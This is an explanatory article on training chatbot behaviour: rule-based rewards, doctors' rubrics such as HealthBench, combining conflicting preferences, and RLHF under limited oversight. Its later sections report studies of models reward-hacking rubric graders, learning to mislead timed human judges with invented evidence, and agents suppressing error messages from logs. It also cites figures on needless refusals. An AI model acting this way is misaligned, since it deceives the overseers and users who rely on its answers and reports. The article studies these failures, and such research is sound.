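OpenAI also added synthetic examples of good refusals to supervised fine-tuning, so that GPT-4 would produce similar ones for the classifier to reward. To discourage needless refusals, it had models rewrite harmful prompts into very similar harmless ones, and used the classifier to check that GPT-4 answered them.

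In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, and handled sensitive requests, such as those for medical advice, in line with company policy 29% more often. On a standard set of prompts, it produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. But GPT-4 was also a more capable model, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the rubrics.

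Comparisons between the early and launch versions of GPT-4 are more relevant, but many that OpenAI published were single, hand-picked examples. The launch version suggested duty-free shops to the person looking for cheap cigarettes. It did worse when asked to express hatred of Jews in a way Twitter would not remove, and wrote a formal sentence declaring dislike of people who follow Judaism. OpenAI also reported that accuracy on tests of factual claims rose from about 30% in an earlier version to about 60%. It credited the improvement to its work to reduce made-up facts, which used answers flagged by users and corrections written by GPT-4.

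### Splitting a policy into small questions

OpenAI later published a more developed form of the method in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), which explains why the company wanted to rely less on raters for this work. When raters in one experiment ranked replies to people asking about self-harm, some favoured replies that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped people elsewhere. Correcting such a mistake often means paying for new judgements, whereas a developer can change a written rule directly. According to The Decoder's *Rule-Based Rewards*, OpenAI says it has used such rewards since GPT-4.

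Mu and colleagues found that models were better at answering narrow questions than at applying a whole policy at once. They therefore split the policy into statements that are either true or false, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response contains judgmental language". A grader model estimates the probability that each is true, and the developer adds the results to the usual score:

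total reward = reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Each φ is the probability the grader assigns to one statement or to a combination of statements, such as those that make up an ideal refusal. The researchers fit the weights w on synthetic answers whose correct ranking follows from the rules, so that the total reward puts the answers in that order. For a request that calls for a refusal, a model might write one perfect refusal, two judgmental or illogical ones, and one answer that complies.

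The researchers labelled only 518 answers by hand and used them to improve the grader's instructions. Sparrow, an earlier project that also used rules, had collected more than 14,000 conversations annotated by people. However, the method needs a capable grader. The smallest one they tried was right about 44% of the time, worse than tossing a coin, and the largest about 94%.

The result was measured with an F1 score, which is high only if a model is both safe and useful. The model trained with rules scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for one trained on raters' judgements about safety. The two were similarly safe, and the first scored higher mainly because it made fewer needless refusals. A model trained only to be helpful, with no special safety training, scored 95.8, so the improvement over that model was much smaller.

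An apology is easy to recognise. The researchers assumed that the relevant people had already agreed on what the model should refuse and how it should refuse. Experts can contribute most where the rules themselves require specialist knowledge, as in medicine.

### Turning doctors' judgement into points

HealthBench, a test that OpenAI published in 2025, grades chatbots' answers to health questions. TechRound reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries worked on it. The test contains 5,000 conversations, each ending with a message for the chatbot to answer. Doctors wrote 48,562 criteria for grading the answers, about ten per conversation. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that some conversations were synthetic, that others came from people trying to make models fail, and that OpenAI selected the conversations for difficulty.

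The doctors do not have to read each new answer. GPT-4.1 checks it against the criteria for that conversation, adding up to 10 points for each good feature and subtracting points for harmful ones. Take an invented example in which a man writes that his father has had a tight chest for an hour and is sweating. The doctors' list might be:

- tells him to call an ambulance now: +10
- explains what to do while waiting: +5
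- uses plain language: +5
- suggests trying an antacid first: −8

One answer says to call an ambulance and is clearly written, but also suggests trying an antacid first. It earns 10 + 5 − 8 = 7 of the 20 available points, a score of 0.35. Another says only "Ring emergency medical services immediately", which the grader rates as a little formal, and earns 10 points, or 0.50. If the doctors had left out the negative criterion, the first answer would have won, 0.75 to 0.50, despite its dangerous advice.

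OpenAI checked the grader, GPT-4.1, by comparing its judgements with doctors'. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the grader agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with one another. This is reassuring if doctors' disagreements are mostly random, but less so if the grader's errors all favour the same kind of answer, because a chatbot could learn to exploit them.

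Scores on HealthBench rose quickly. The table shows the scores OpenAI published in 2025 for the full test and for a harder subset of 1,000 conversations. It also includes scores on HealthBench Professional, a later test of 525 cases. Those scores come from OpenAI, as reported by Wizwand's *Clinical Reasoning on HealthBench Professional (525 cases)* (2026) and Vellum.

| Model | HealthBench | Hard selection | HealthBench Professional |
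|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 0.0 | – |
| o1 | 41.8 | 7.9 | – |
| o3 | 59.8 | 31.6 | – |
| GPT-5 | – | – | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | – | – | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 63.4 |

The two tests are not comparable. The newer one also deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000, so that a model can't raise its score simply by writing more. Astra's score is less certain than the others because OpenAI revised the HealthBench figures in the model's system card on 22 September 2026 after finding a misconfiguration.

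Averages can also hide dangerous failures. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that HealthBench scores fell by a third when researchers looked at models' worst performance instead of their average. Models were still unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information.

By April 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3 were outscoring doctors who wrote their own answers, The Decoder reports. The models may have given better advice, or the scoring checklist may suit answers that mention many things. In a later comparison, reported in OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians wrote replies with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and a separate panel of doctors compared them directly with models' replies. Across 3,500 reviewed responses, the panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians on every quality it considered, including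 accuracy. This is better evidence than a checklist score, though OpenAI designed the comparison, and writing a reply to a described case is only a small part of a doctor's work.

### Clinicians and conversations about distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes a project in which clinicians' judgements shaped both the training and the testing of a model. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors took part. Some wrote ideal replies to people with mental health problems. Others analysed or rated models' replies, or advised on the general approach.

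OpenAI wrote detailed guides to conversations involving psychosis or mania, self-harm or suicide, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. The guides described good and bad replies, and outside experts reviewed the company's definitions and policies. OpenAI then used the guides to train ChatGPT's default GPT-5 model and to measure its behaviour. In one published example, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The reply acknowledges the user's fear, says that no aircraft can do this, and suggests ways to calm down and people to contact.

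OpenAI also revised the Model Spec to say that a model should respect users' relationships with other people and avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be linked to distress. It made crisis hotlines easier to reach, added reminders to take a break, and sent some sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones.

The company measured the results of the 3 October update in three ways.

| Subject | Fall in undesired answers since GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | Acceptable answers in August and October versions of GPT-5, judged by models | Estimated fall in undesired answers in real use since August |
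|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% | 27% → 92% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 77% → 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50% → 97% | 80% |

The clinicians' figures are the most informative because they are based on 1,814 answers that mental health specialists read. The new model still gave 61 undesired answers for every 100 from GPT-4o, a fall of 39%. These were deliberately difficult conversations, so the failure rate in ordinary use would be lower.

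The automated scores warrant more caution. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built the new tests around cases its existing models handled badly, so the August version was bound to score poorly. OpenAI also trained the October version using the same guides that define an acceptable answer, so an omission in the guides could affect both the model and the test. The update mostly improved results on older tests, but accuracy on a set of factual questions fell from 46% to 44%.

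The estimates for real use depend on finding rare conversations. OpenAI estimates that about one message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of other messages would produce about 100 false alarms for each real case. OpenAI says its figures may change considerably as its methods improve.

The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable. That is close to the 72.6% among InstructGPT's paid raters, although the tasks were different. The same rough calculation as for those raters suggests that 13% to 18% of the clinicians' verdicts go against what most of the clinicians would say. A rubric has to pick one side in such cases, and the model then applies that choice to everyone.

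Conversations that become dangerous gradually have remained a problem. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations. It later introduced safety summaries to help ChatGPT notice risks that emerge over time, but still described this as "a difficult, long-term challenge". In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that GPT-6 Astra handled such situations more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless requests.

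### How far can a few experts' judgement reach?

Rubrics let a few experts influence many conversations. According to OpenAI, more than 260 physicians have reviewed over 700,000 model answers, and their feedback becomes rubrics and other criteria. More than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week, nearly 900,000 per physician, so a group of that size could not read the answers one by one.

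OpenAI describes these rubrics mainly as a way to measure answers. When a developer also trains on a rubric, the model is rewarded for answers the grader accepts, whether or not an expert would. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. At Scale AI, they trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 scientific prompts, each with its own rubric. The weaker GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in some runs, and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B graded them in others. Three leading models from different companies then checked the results using the same rubrics.

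The researchers looked at criteria for which the model had only recently begun to earn credit and counted how often all three checkers rejected that credit. With the weak grader on medical prompts, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training, and the model's reward kept rising while its score from the checkers levelled off. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak grader peaked and then lost a quarter of its improvement, while the model trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end.

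Both graders made the same kinds of mistake, but the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave full credit when an answer covered only one part of a two-part criterion, counted points the answer only hinted at, or accepted statements that were only roughly on the right subject. In a medical rubric, an answer could therefore earn full marks for "recommends the drug and warns against taking it with alcohol" without giving the warning. Writing the two parts as separate criteria would make this mistake less likely.

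Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect the problem without expensive checkers. They show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and calculate how likely it would have been to write the same answers without seeing the rubric:

gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

The gap is usually negative and moves towards zero as the model learns to satisfy the rubric unprompted. With the weak grader, the gap stopped closing partway through training, at about the time the checkers' scores peaked, while the training reward continued to rise. A developer could use this stall as a signal to stop training.

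It would not reveal a fault in the rubric itself. Even when the model was trained with the strong grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but judges who saw no rubric preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect this happened because most of the criteria rewarded answers for including something. All the criteria in their data carried positive points, so an answer could gain points for ten correct statements and lose none for an eleventh that was false. Their only evidence for this explanation is a correlation, but the pattern resembles the invented antacid example, in which removing the negative criterion changed the winner.

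Other researchers have studied how to make rubrics harder to exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a grader known biases so that they can see when a model begins to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the rubric keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues for repairing defects in the rubric before training begins, in addition to using such methods. For a medical rubric, an expert would still have to judge whether a repair was medically sound.

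Experts can read a rubric and object to a line in it, which they can't do with an ordinary reward model. Researchers at OpenAI have tried to make reward models easier to inspect by searching for a written rubric that leads a model judge to make the same choices as the reward model. They do this by minimising the KL divergence between the two sets of preferences. If the match is close, a clinician could read the rubric and notice, for example, that the reward model favours long answers or answers that refer everyone to an American hotline.

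## Whose judgements count when people disagree?

A readable rubric would let a clinician see which answers a reward model favours, but not whether the model should favour them. That depends partly on why people disagree about the answers. Someone may have made a mistake, or people may have read the answers equally carefully but want different things from a chatbot.

### Mistakes and conflicting values

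Suppose raters compare two answers about loan repayments, and only one has the sum right. Raters who choose the other answer are wrong, and additional raters will usually outvote them. If each rater picks the correct answer 84% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three raters is right 93% of the time and a majority of five 97%. Adding raters may not correct mistakes that they share, such as overlooking errors in confident prose.

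Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to tell his religious parents that he has lost his faith. One answer urges honesty and another suggests keeping the peace. Asking more people which answer they prefer would measure their disagreement more precisely but would not resolve it.

The two kinds of disagreement can look identical in the data. A 60% vote for one answer could come from people who share a goal but often misjudge how to reach it, or from two groups with different values. A developer could learn more by giving the same people the relevant facts and asking them again. Those who had made a mistake would tend to change their answers, while those with different values would mostly keep theirs.

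### A mild majority and a badly served minority

A single reward model handles a conflict of values badly when one side has much more at stake. Imagine that 60 people slightly prefer answer A to answer B, and each gains 1 from getting it. Another 40 are much worse off with A, and each loses 5. Giving everyone A instead of B has a total effect of

60 × 1 − 40 × 5 = −140

If everyone chooses the answer that suits them, A wins 60% of the comparisons and the reward model scores it 0.405 higher, the same gap as in the earlier example with 100 raters. As before, training with β = 0.1 could raise A's share of the chatbot's answers from 50% to about 98%. The expected total effect would then fall from −70 to about −138.

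This happens because a comparison records which option a person prefers but not how strongly. If the 40 people lost only 0.1 each, A would have a total effect of +56, but the comparisons would be the same.

The data can partly reflect how strong people's preferences are if those with mild preferences choose less consistently. If the gains and losses in the example were Bradley-Terry scores, each of the 60 would pick A only 73% of the time, and the 40 would almost never pick it. A would then win 44% of comparisons, and the reward model would favour B. But a developer can't rely on this, because a careful rater may be perfectly consistent about a trivial preference.

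Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give a more realistic example. A company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college, using ratings from its customers, most of whom have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less. Most users benefit slightly, but some students miss information they need to afford college.

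The company could ask people how much each answer matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model fitted to such scores by ordinary regression learns the average benefit, which for A is −1.4 per person. However, a single person who reports a loss of 100 would outweigh 99 people who each gain 1, even if the report was insincere. The researchers warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

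### The voting rule inside the reward model

Siththaranjan and colleagues also worked out how a reward model combines conflicting judgements. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is not given to the reward model, such as the rater's identity. They proved that, with unlimited data and every pair of answers compared equally often, a model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is, in effect, the average share of people who prefer it to each of the other answers.

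The majority's choice wins when there are two answers, but it may lose when there are three. For example, if 60 people rank the answers A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A, then B may win even though most people prefer A.

| Answer | Share preferring it to A | Share preferring it to B | Share preferring it to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
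| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers A to each of the other answers, but B has the highest average, so the reward model would score B highest. This is not obviously unfair, because everyone ranks B first or second, whereas 40 people rank A last. But the result depends on C, which nobody ranks first. Without C, A would beat B by 60 to 40. A developer can therefore change which answer wins, even by accident, by changing the alternatives that people see.

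The majority could also get its way by lying. If the 60 people claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters have this incentive to misreport their preferences. An organised group of users might do so, though a paid rater has little reason to.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review of how machine learning systems make collective decisions, cites Dai and Fleisig's objection that training a chatbot differs from holding an election. An election has a fixed list of candidates, while a chatbot can write an enormous range of answers and changes as the developer collects data. The Borda result is therefore a better guide to the kind of compromise a reward model makes than to the exact winner.

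The compromise is harmless if hidden context scatters people's judgements in the same way for every answer, as simple random error would, because the reward model still ranks answers by their average benefit. The ranking can be wrong when hidden context affects judgements of some answers much more than others, as a student's income does with advice about grants. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it has.

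### Learning a range of scores

Their proposal, distributional preference learning, is to make the disagreement visible. The reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single number. In one version, the range is a bell curve with an average μ and a width σ, and the training loss becomes

loss = −log Φ((μ(chosen) − μ(rejected)) / √(σ(chosen)² + σ(rejected)²))

Here Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A wide curve indicates that people's judgements of the answer depend on information the model does not have. More data will not necessarily narrow it. The model has to learn the width from patterns across many comparisons, because a 60% vote between two answers is equally consistent with a mild shared preference and a deep split.

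The researchers tested this on comparisons that Anthropic had collected separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They mixed the two sets and hid which standard each rater had applied. In the bell-curve version, the answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model learned only from the helpfulness data, 77% when it learned only from the harmlessness data, and 53% when it learned from the mixture. The lower figure for the mixture revealed the conflict between the two standards, even though the data didn't label them.

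They then tested reward models on pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, one safe and one harmful. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. A version that learned a probability for each of several score levels did worse by itself, at 32.1%, but the rate fell to 13.4% when the researchers ranked answers by a pessimistic score near the bottom of each range. Its accuracy at predicting which answer raters found more helpful was then 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

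Groups of people with conflicting values may be harder to detect than the conflicting instructions used in this test. A pessimistic score would also give a minority something close to a veto. That would help the 40 people in the example if the model learned how badly A served them, but it might also lead a chatbot to avoid accurate answers that a few people strongly dislike.

### Asking more kinds of people

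However a developer combines judgements, the result leaves out the views of people who were never asked, so some researchers have tried to recruit a wider range of people.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) presents feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, who held 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models. It focused on controversial subjects where the researchers expected people and cultures to disagree. It included samples that match the UK and US censuses, and it links each rating to a detailed profile of the rater. Developers can therefore check whether a disagreement is related to traits such as age or country, which is impossible with anonymous comparisons. But the dataset averages only 20 people per country, too few to represent most of the countries.

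Annotators for Meta's Community Alignment dataset, released in 2025, could choose from four answers instead of two. More options help only if they differ in ways that matter to people. For example, if all four answers urged a man who had lost his faith to tell his parents, annotators who thought he should keep quiet would have no answer that matched their view.

Better sampling also leaves open how to combine the judgements. A perfectly representative survey of the 100 people in the example would still record 60 votes for A and 40 for B.

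### What OpenAI did with public input

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to use public opinion to revise the Model Spec, the company's written rules for its models. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, about a third of them in the US. They had to read English but could explain their views in their own language. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four answers to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI had generated three of the answers to represent different realistic opinions, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth.

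Participants did not read the Model Spec. OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Spec and compared its rankings with the participants'. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time, and especially often on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure could mean that everyone objected to a fifth of the rankings, or that a fifth of the people objected to nearly all of them, which would be much worse for that minority. OpenAI acknowledged that earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec, so some of the agreement may reflect that training rather than the rules.

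OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. In one, a model suggested changes and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. The researcher inferred that people would want the chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, a point the automated method missed. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the proposals, but nobody asked the participants whether the final versions matched what they had meant.

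One change OpenAI adopted concerned political content. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary, the old wording allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group. The new wording allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience", whatever the topic, politician or party. The change mostly clarified the existing rule.

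OpenAI did not adopt two more substantial requests, according to both OwnYourAI and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). Many participants wanted the chatbot to write political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI declined because of the risk of large-scale political targeting. Many also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle but postponed the change, saying it needed more research and product work. The version of the Spec that OpenAI (2025) published that October still restricted both.

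There was a reasonable argument for overriding the participants on political targeting. They had judged individual answers, but the danger comes from millions of tailored messages. In one of the Spec's examples, a father of two asks the chatbot to change his mind about a candidate. The chatbot should give him relevant information and general arguments for the other candidate, but it should not tailor its persuasion to him, because otherwise anyone could pose as the person they wanted to manipulate. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* also prohibits campaigns from using its models to produce individualised messages for distribution, even if a person checks each one.

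Still, the exercise was a consultation, and OpenAI decided which views to act on. The company said it was less likely to adopt changes to its highest-ranking rules. Public input may help a minority by bringing a problem to the company's attention, but a representative sample of this size would include about ten people from a group that makes up 1% of the population. Participants were at least judging prompts they had not written, so they had less reason to reward flattery than people rating replies to their own opinions.

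### One standard for everyone

A developer can also write the rules itself and train the model to follow them, as OpenAI did with GPT-4's refusals. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as a public reference that people can use to understand, criticise and help improve the company's approach.

A written rule can protect people who would lose a vote. The company in the Pell Grant example could require its chatbot to mention financial aid whenever a student asks about costs. Poorer students would then get the information they need, and wealthier students would only have to skip a sentence. OpenAI's Spec also forbids hateful content about groups such as religious minorities and disabled people, however many users might enjoy it. But such protection depends on the developer noticing the minority and caring about its interests. It can also vary from place to place, since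 OpenAI's models may leave out information to comply with local law, though the Spec requires them to tell the user what kind of information is missing and why.

A shared standard can also forbid flattery in conversations where the user would reward it, but chatbots don't always comply with such standards. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers, using other models as judges. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed the company's published principles 84% of the time on average, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 followed the Model Spec 79% of the time, with lower scores on rules such as avoiding political manipulation. Newer models may do better. The judge for each of these scores was a model from the same company, so it may have misread some rules in the same way as the tested model.

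### A different answer for each user

Some disagreements disappear if people can get different answers. Giving A to the 60 people who like it and B to the other 40 has a total effect of +60, compared with −140 for giving everyone A and 0 for giving everyone B.

The chatbot first has to work out which group a user belongs to. Giving A to one of the 40 by mistake does enough harm to cancel the benefit to five of the 60. The chatbot should therefore give A only when the probability that the user is one of the 60 is more than five-sixths. In the Pell Grant example, it would need to have or infer the student's income, which some students may not want to reveal.

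Developers can already learn one person's preferences from their requests for revision, using UPSHIFT, a method that Wang and colleagues developed. It raised the score for written answers from 68.8% to 76.4% on a test of whether a model still follows a stated preference after a long stretch of unrelated conversation. It is less clear how well the method captures real disagreement. The researchers built their 40 simulated users from public LinkedIn profiles, which describe people's careers but not how they like a chatbot to answer. A model then played each user and chose between answers, so the results may partly measure the model's predictions of what an accountant or a nurse would like.

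Personalisation has a clear advantage for minorities, because they do not need to outvote anyone. But it also makes flattery easier. A chatbot that has learned to give someone short answers or more mathematical detail is adapting to a harmless preference, but a similar method could teach it that the person dislikes being contradicted. Wang and colleagues did not test for this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that chatbots agreed with doubtful claims more often when they had a profile of the user.

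Personalisation also cannot settle disagreements about how to treat other people. The Spec gives the example of a user who wants a letter that plays on his neighbour John's insecurities to turn John against the mayor. A chatbot perfectly personalised to the user would write the letter without giving John a say.

OpenAI's solution is to combine personalisation with shared limits. It expects that no single set of behaviours will suit everyone, and has suggested that it might eventually offer several defaults reflecting different values. Personalisation makes sense for tone, level of detail and advice that mainly affects the person asking. But someone still has to set the shared limits, and the most serious disagreements are often about those limits.

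### Are preferences the right target?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that the problem goes deeper than how to combine conflicting preferences, because preferences are a poor target even when everyone agrees. It proposes that AI systems should instead meet standards appropriate to their social role, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on.

The objection is worth taking seriously partly because a preference leaves out the reasons behind it. Suppose everyone prefers a doctor's cautious answer to a blunt one. Some may value caution itself, others may think the blunt answer is wrong, and others may dislike its tone. A developer can't learn from their unanimous preference what the chatbot should do when the blunt answer is correct and the patient needs to act quickly. People can also agree on something they have no right to. For example, manipulative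 letters to users' neighbours would be unacceptable even if every user wanted them.

People's preferences may also adapt to their circumstances. A student who has never expected to afford college may show no interest in information about grants. A chatbot trained on that student's choices would learn to leave grants out, even though hearing about them could change what the student thinks is possible. A school careers adviser's job includes mentioning grants to students who don't ask about them.

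Defenders of training on preferences can reply that developers have no neutral alternative, because someone has to decide what the role of a general-purpose assistant requires, and people disagree about that too. A careers adviser has a recognised profession to draw on, but no single profession covers a chatbot that might be asked for legal advice, a love poem and a defence of a tax policy within an hour. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* makes the related point that every method of learning from preferences contains a rule for making collective decisions, whether or not the developer chose it deliberately.

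The reply is right that a developer has to choose, but some choices are still better than others. People's preferences can be treated as evidence about what would help them, and overruled when the developer has a good reason. In the college example, if 80 out of 100 students preferred not to read about the grant, the company could keep the information short and still include it for the other 20.

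## What happens when people cannot tell whether an answer is right?

Often nobody knows which answer is better. Someone who asks a chatbot to check a contract may be unable to spot a missed clause, and so may a rater with only ten minutes. Raters can reward only what looks right to them, so if a wrong answer looks as good as a right one, training will reward both. Convincing answers may also be easier for a chatbot to produce than correct ones.

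Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three scores: whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time thinks it is correct, and how highly the reward model rates it. Training raises the reward model's score. In the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues studied, a developer could discover the problem by asking people, who would see that the answers had got worse. Wen and colleagues were worried about a case in which people's approval also rises but correctness does not.

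### An experiment with timed judges

The researchers chose two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a Python program to solve a problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed all of its tests, 34 on average. They used PPO to train models with 7 billion parameters.

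For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's earlier judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. There were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for the programming task. In a pilot, people had mostly checked programs by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests in the set. This reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, almost as strongly as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

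The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per answer, and 10 computer science or electronic engineering students, who had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. They assessed answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| | Reading, reward from earlier judgements | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
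|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Judges' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that judges accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. For the last row, the researchers used only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of questions does not explain the increase. In the first column, judges ended up doing worse than chance.

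The first two rows also give a rough indication of what went wrong. If correctness had not changed, the judges would have accepted about 14 more wrong programs per 100 programs, while recognising correct ones as often as before. In the first reading test, they would have accepted about 11 more wrong answers per 100 answers but also about 5 fewer right ones, so some of the added error there seems to come from general confusion rather than successful persuasion.

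The judges' comments help explain the errors. Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which alerted the judges. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more believable. In one case it made up quotations full of statistics, and a judge cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so the judges relied more on their own tests. One of its programs passed every test the judge thought of but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's attempt at the same problem. The judges put slightly more effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending 558 seconds on average, up from 540, and writing slightly more tests.

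Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. These models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled the judges far less often. This suggests that the imperfect rewards caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

### Does the result hold up?

The experiment is now in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, they acknowledge that their evidence is not comprehensive, but doubt that the original findings reveal much about standard training, in which developers optimise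 for annotators' judgements rather than users'.

The criticism is serious enough that the percentages in the table can't be taken as estimates of what happens to commercial chatbots. Even without the code, readers can see that the programming result is also limited, because a reward for passing two easy tests leaves an obvious loophole, and a developer with 34 tests would normally use more of them.

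*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some independent support for the general concern. It compared a model before and after RLHF on a test called Marketplace. After training, more than 80% of the model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, which the paper describes as a 48% increase. The answers also contained more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with statements that are literally true). This shows that satisfaction and misleading language can rise together. It is weaker evidence that training makes people worse at spotting errors, because a satisfaction rating is not a judgment of correctness.

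Hosking and colleagues found that raters overlook errors in assertive answers, which supports the same conclusion without relying on RLHF. There is good evidence that people can mistake a convincing answer for a correct one, and that training can reward chatbots for convincing but incorrect answers. It is much less certain how often ordinary training makes a chatbot better at misleading the people who judge it.

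### Judges who see only part of the work

People can also misjudge a result when they can't see some of the evidence. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes a robotic hand that was trained to grasp an object using ratings from people watching flat images. The hand learned to move between the object and the viewer instead, because from that angle people couldn't tell this from a real grasp.

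Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens when a chatbot acts on a computer and the judge sees only a log. They assume that the judge considers what might have happened, given the log, and rates the average value of those possibilities:

apparent value = sum of (probability that the judge gives to each possibility × its true value)

Suppose that an agent, meaning a chatbot that carries out tasks using software tools, tries to install a program and fails. The failure has a value of −5. The agent can leave the error message in the log or suppress it, and suppressing it makes the outcome worse, at −6, because the user won't know that anything needs fixing. If the judge sees no message, the agent may have hidden a failure, or it may never have tried to install the program, which would have a value of 0. A judge who thinks there is a 10% chance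 of a hidden failure gives the silent log an apparent value of

0.1 × (−6) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.6

The honest log has an apparent value of −5. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the judge would choose the silent log about 99% of the time, even though the silent log's true value is lower. The judge would prefer the honest log only if they thought the chance of a hidden failure was greater than five in six.

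The judge in this example could be sensible. If agents rarely hide errors at the start of training, 10% may be too high an estimate. But training on the judge's choices makes hiding errors more common, so the estimate goes out of date.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the agent looks better because the judge overestimates it more. A suspicious judge creates the opposite problem, overjustification, in which the agent wastes effort proving that it did well. In their example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, and the user prefers a short log. If the judge takes the lack of a message to mean that the agent skipped the installation, the agent learns to produce a long log anyway. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next step.

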